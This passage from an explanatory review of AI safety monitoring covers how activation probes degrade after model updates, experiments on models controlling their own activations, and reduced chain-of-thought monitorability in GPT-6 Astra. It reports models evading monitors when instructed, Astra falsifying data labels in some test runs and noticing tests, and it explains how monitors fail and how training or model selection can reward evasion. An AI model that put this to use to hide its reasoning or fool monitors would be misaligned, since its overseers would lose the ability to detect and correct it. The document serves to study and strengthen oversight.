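Small losses in AUROC came with larger losses in detection at the strict thresholds that operators use. Across all the updates, the median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. In an additional check of only 12 cases, probes that read responses lost more than twice as much AUROC as probes that read prompts, which is a concern for monitors that work during generation.

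The information was usually still there. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another method, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns how the activations have shifted, and converts the new ones back into a form the old probe can use. It repaired all 111 damaged probes that Duan tried it on. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained as little as half of the lost AUROC, but probes for personal data recovered almost completely.

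*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a larger decline, in which the probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps. A similar conversion restored it. The paper also describes a failure that retraining cannot fix, in which the information disappears from the activations. Other models change less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model often, but not always, still work on the version trained to follow instructions. A developer therefore has to measure how well the probes still work after each update.

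### Whether a model can control its own activations

People can learn to control some of their own brain activity if they see a measurement of it, a technique called neurofeedback. For example, a person looks at frightening pictures and tries to lower a score based on the brain's fear response. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

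The researchers showed a model up to 256 sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. Each had a label showing whether the model's activations for that sentence were high or low along a chosen direction, much as a linear probe would score them. In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the control tasks, it had to produce activations that matched a given label, either while writing its own sentence or while processing one the researchers had picked at random.

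The models could report and control their activations along some directions. They did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and better on directions along which the activations varied more. Control was much weaker when the model did not write the text, and close to zero in the early layers. It generally grew with model size. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activations.

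That part may include what safety probes measure, because a probe for harm also relies on a direction with a clear meaning. But the experiment is not a close test of evasion. A model could do well on the reporting task by learning that the labels track morality, without access to its activations. When it writes its own sentence, it can produce "moral" activations by writing something moral, which is what a developer wants. The test with fixed sentences is closer to evasion, and the effect in that test was small.

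The models also received hundreds of labelled examples, whereas a model in ordinary use doesn't see its probe's scores. But these models are old and fairly small, and control increased with size, so current models may not have the same limits. The study shows that some deliberate control is possible, but not that a model would use it to hide harmful behaviour.

### Written reasoning and GPT-6 Astra

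Evidence of deliberate control is stronger for text. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers run monitors that read it for signs of misconduct. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor this way, and that longer reasoning made monitoring easier.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. Much of the difference is because Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap narrows when the two models' reasoning is equally long, but it doesn't close in every test. Monitors given only the model's actions do better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors given everything, as OpenAI's production monitor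 is, generally do worse.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that the model can hide its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without much written reasoning. But the range of such tasks has grown considerably.

OpenAI tries to avoid giving its models an incentive to hide their reasoning, having warned that strong supervision of that reasoning can teach a model to conceal its intent while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. Yet Astra's ability to control its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. The increase coincided with a growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down, but OpenAI does not know the cause. Keeping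 a monitor's scores out of training may therefore not be enough to keep the monitor effective.

Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether Astra behaves better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of that difference could be due to misbehaviour it missed. A test by Apollo Research avoided this problem by counting false data labels directly. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

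These results for Astra all concern written reasoning, so they do not show whether activation probes work better or worse on Astra than on earlier models. Probes might remain more effective than monitors that read written reasoning, because a model computes activations even when it writes no reasoning. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, along with training that encourages models to remain monitorable without rewarding concealment. It also says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned.

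### How well the defences work

Keeping a monitor out of training removes the direct reward for evasion, but it also gives up a training signal that made models more honest in some of these studies. The monitor's scores can still influence training indirectly. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labellers an alarm based on a probe has the same effect as their own method, because the model then learns from labels that depend on the alarm.

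Developers can also select for evasion when they choose between models. Suppose version A misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, while version B misbehaves in 4% and the monitor catches 25%. The monitor flags A in 1.8% of tasks and B in 1%. A developer who picks the version with fewer flags will release the one that misbehaves twice as often.

A second monitor that plays no part in training or selection can reveal whether a model has learned to evade the first. If both monitors flagged 5% of responses before training, and afterwards the first flags 0.5% while the held-out one still flags 4%, the model has mostly learned to evade the first. But the held-out monitor gradually becomes a target too if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes it. It also needs different weaknesses from the first monitor, or the same evasion may work on both.

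The studies of model updates strongly support retraining or realigning probes for each new version. After retraining, the developer needs to reset the threshold and measure detection at a low false alarm rate. Retraining requires correct labels, which are hard to get for deception, and it cannot recover information that the activations no longer contain. Realignment needs no labels, but it assumes that developers can infer from ordinary prompts how the activations for harmful text have changed. This assumption is reasonable after routine fine-tuning but much less safe if a model behaves differently when it expects a test.

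Combining a probe with a text classifier already helps against users' attacks. It should also make evasion harder, because the model would have to change both its words and its activations. The benefit is smaller if the developer trains on both scores, because the model is then optimized against both monitors. If the developer trains on a monitor at all, it seems better to use one kind for training and keep the other for checking. Adding more similar probes is a weaker safeguard, and Wehner and Fritz found it largely unnecessary when they could retrain.

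Unlike with the other defences, a model can't reduce its chance of a random audit by lowering its monitor's score. Audits can also reduce the incentive to lie if the developer penalises the lies they uncover. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, suppose reviewers check a random share *q* of all answers and recognise every lie among them. A lie that the detector misses then gets an average reward of 2 − 3*q*, so honesty gets a higher reward only if reviewers check more than a third of the answers. If the penalty for a lie found in an audit is 100 points instead of 1, checking 1% is enough.

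In practice, an enormous but rare penalty may teach the model little, because the model would almost never receive one during training. Audits also depend on reviewers recognising the harm, and reviewers have less evidence when the model writes down less of its reasoning.
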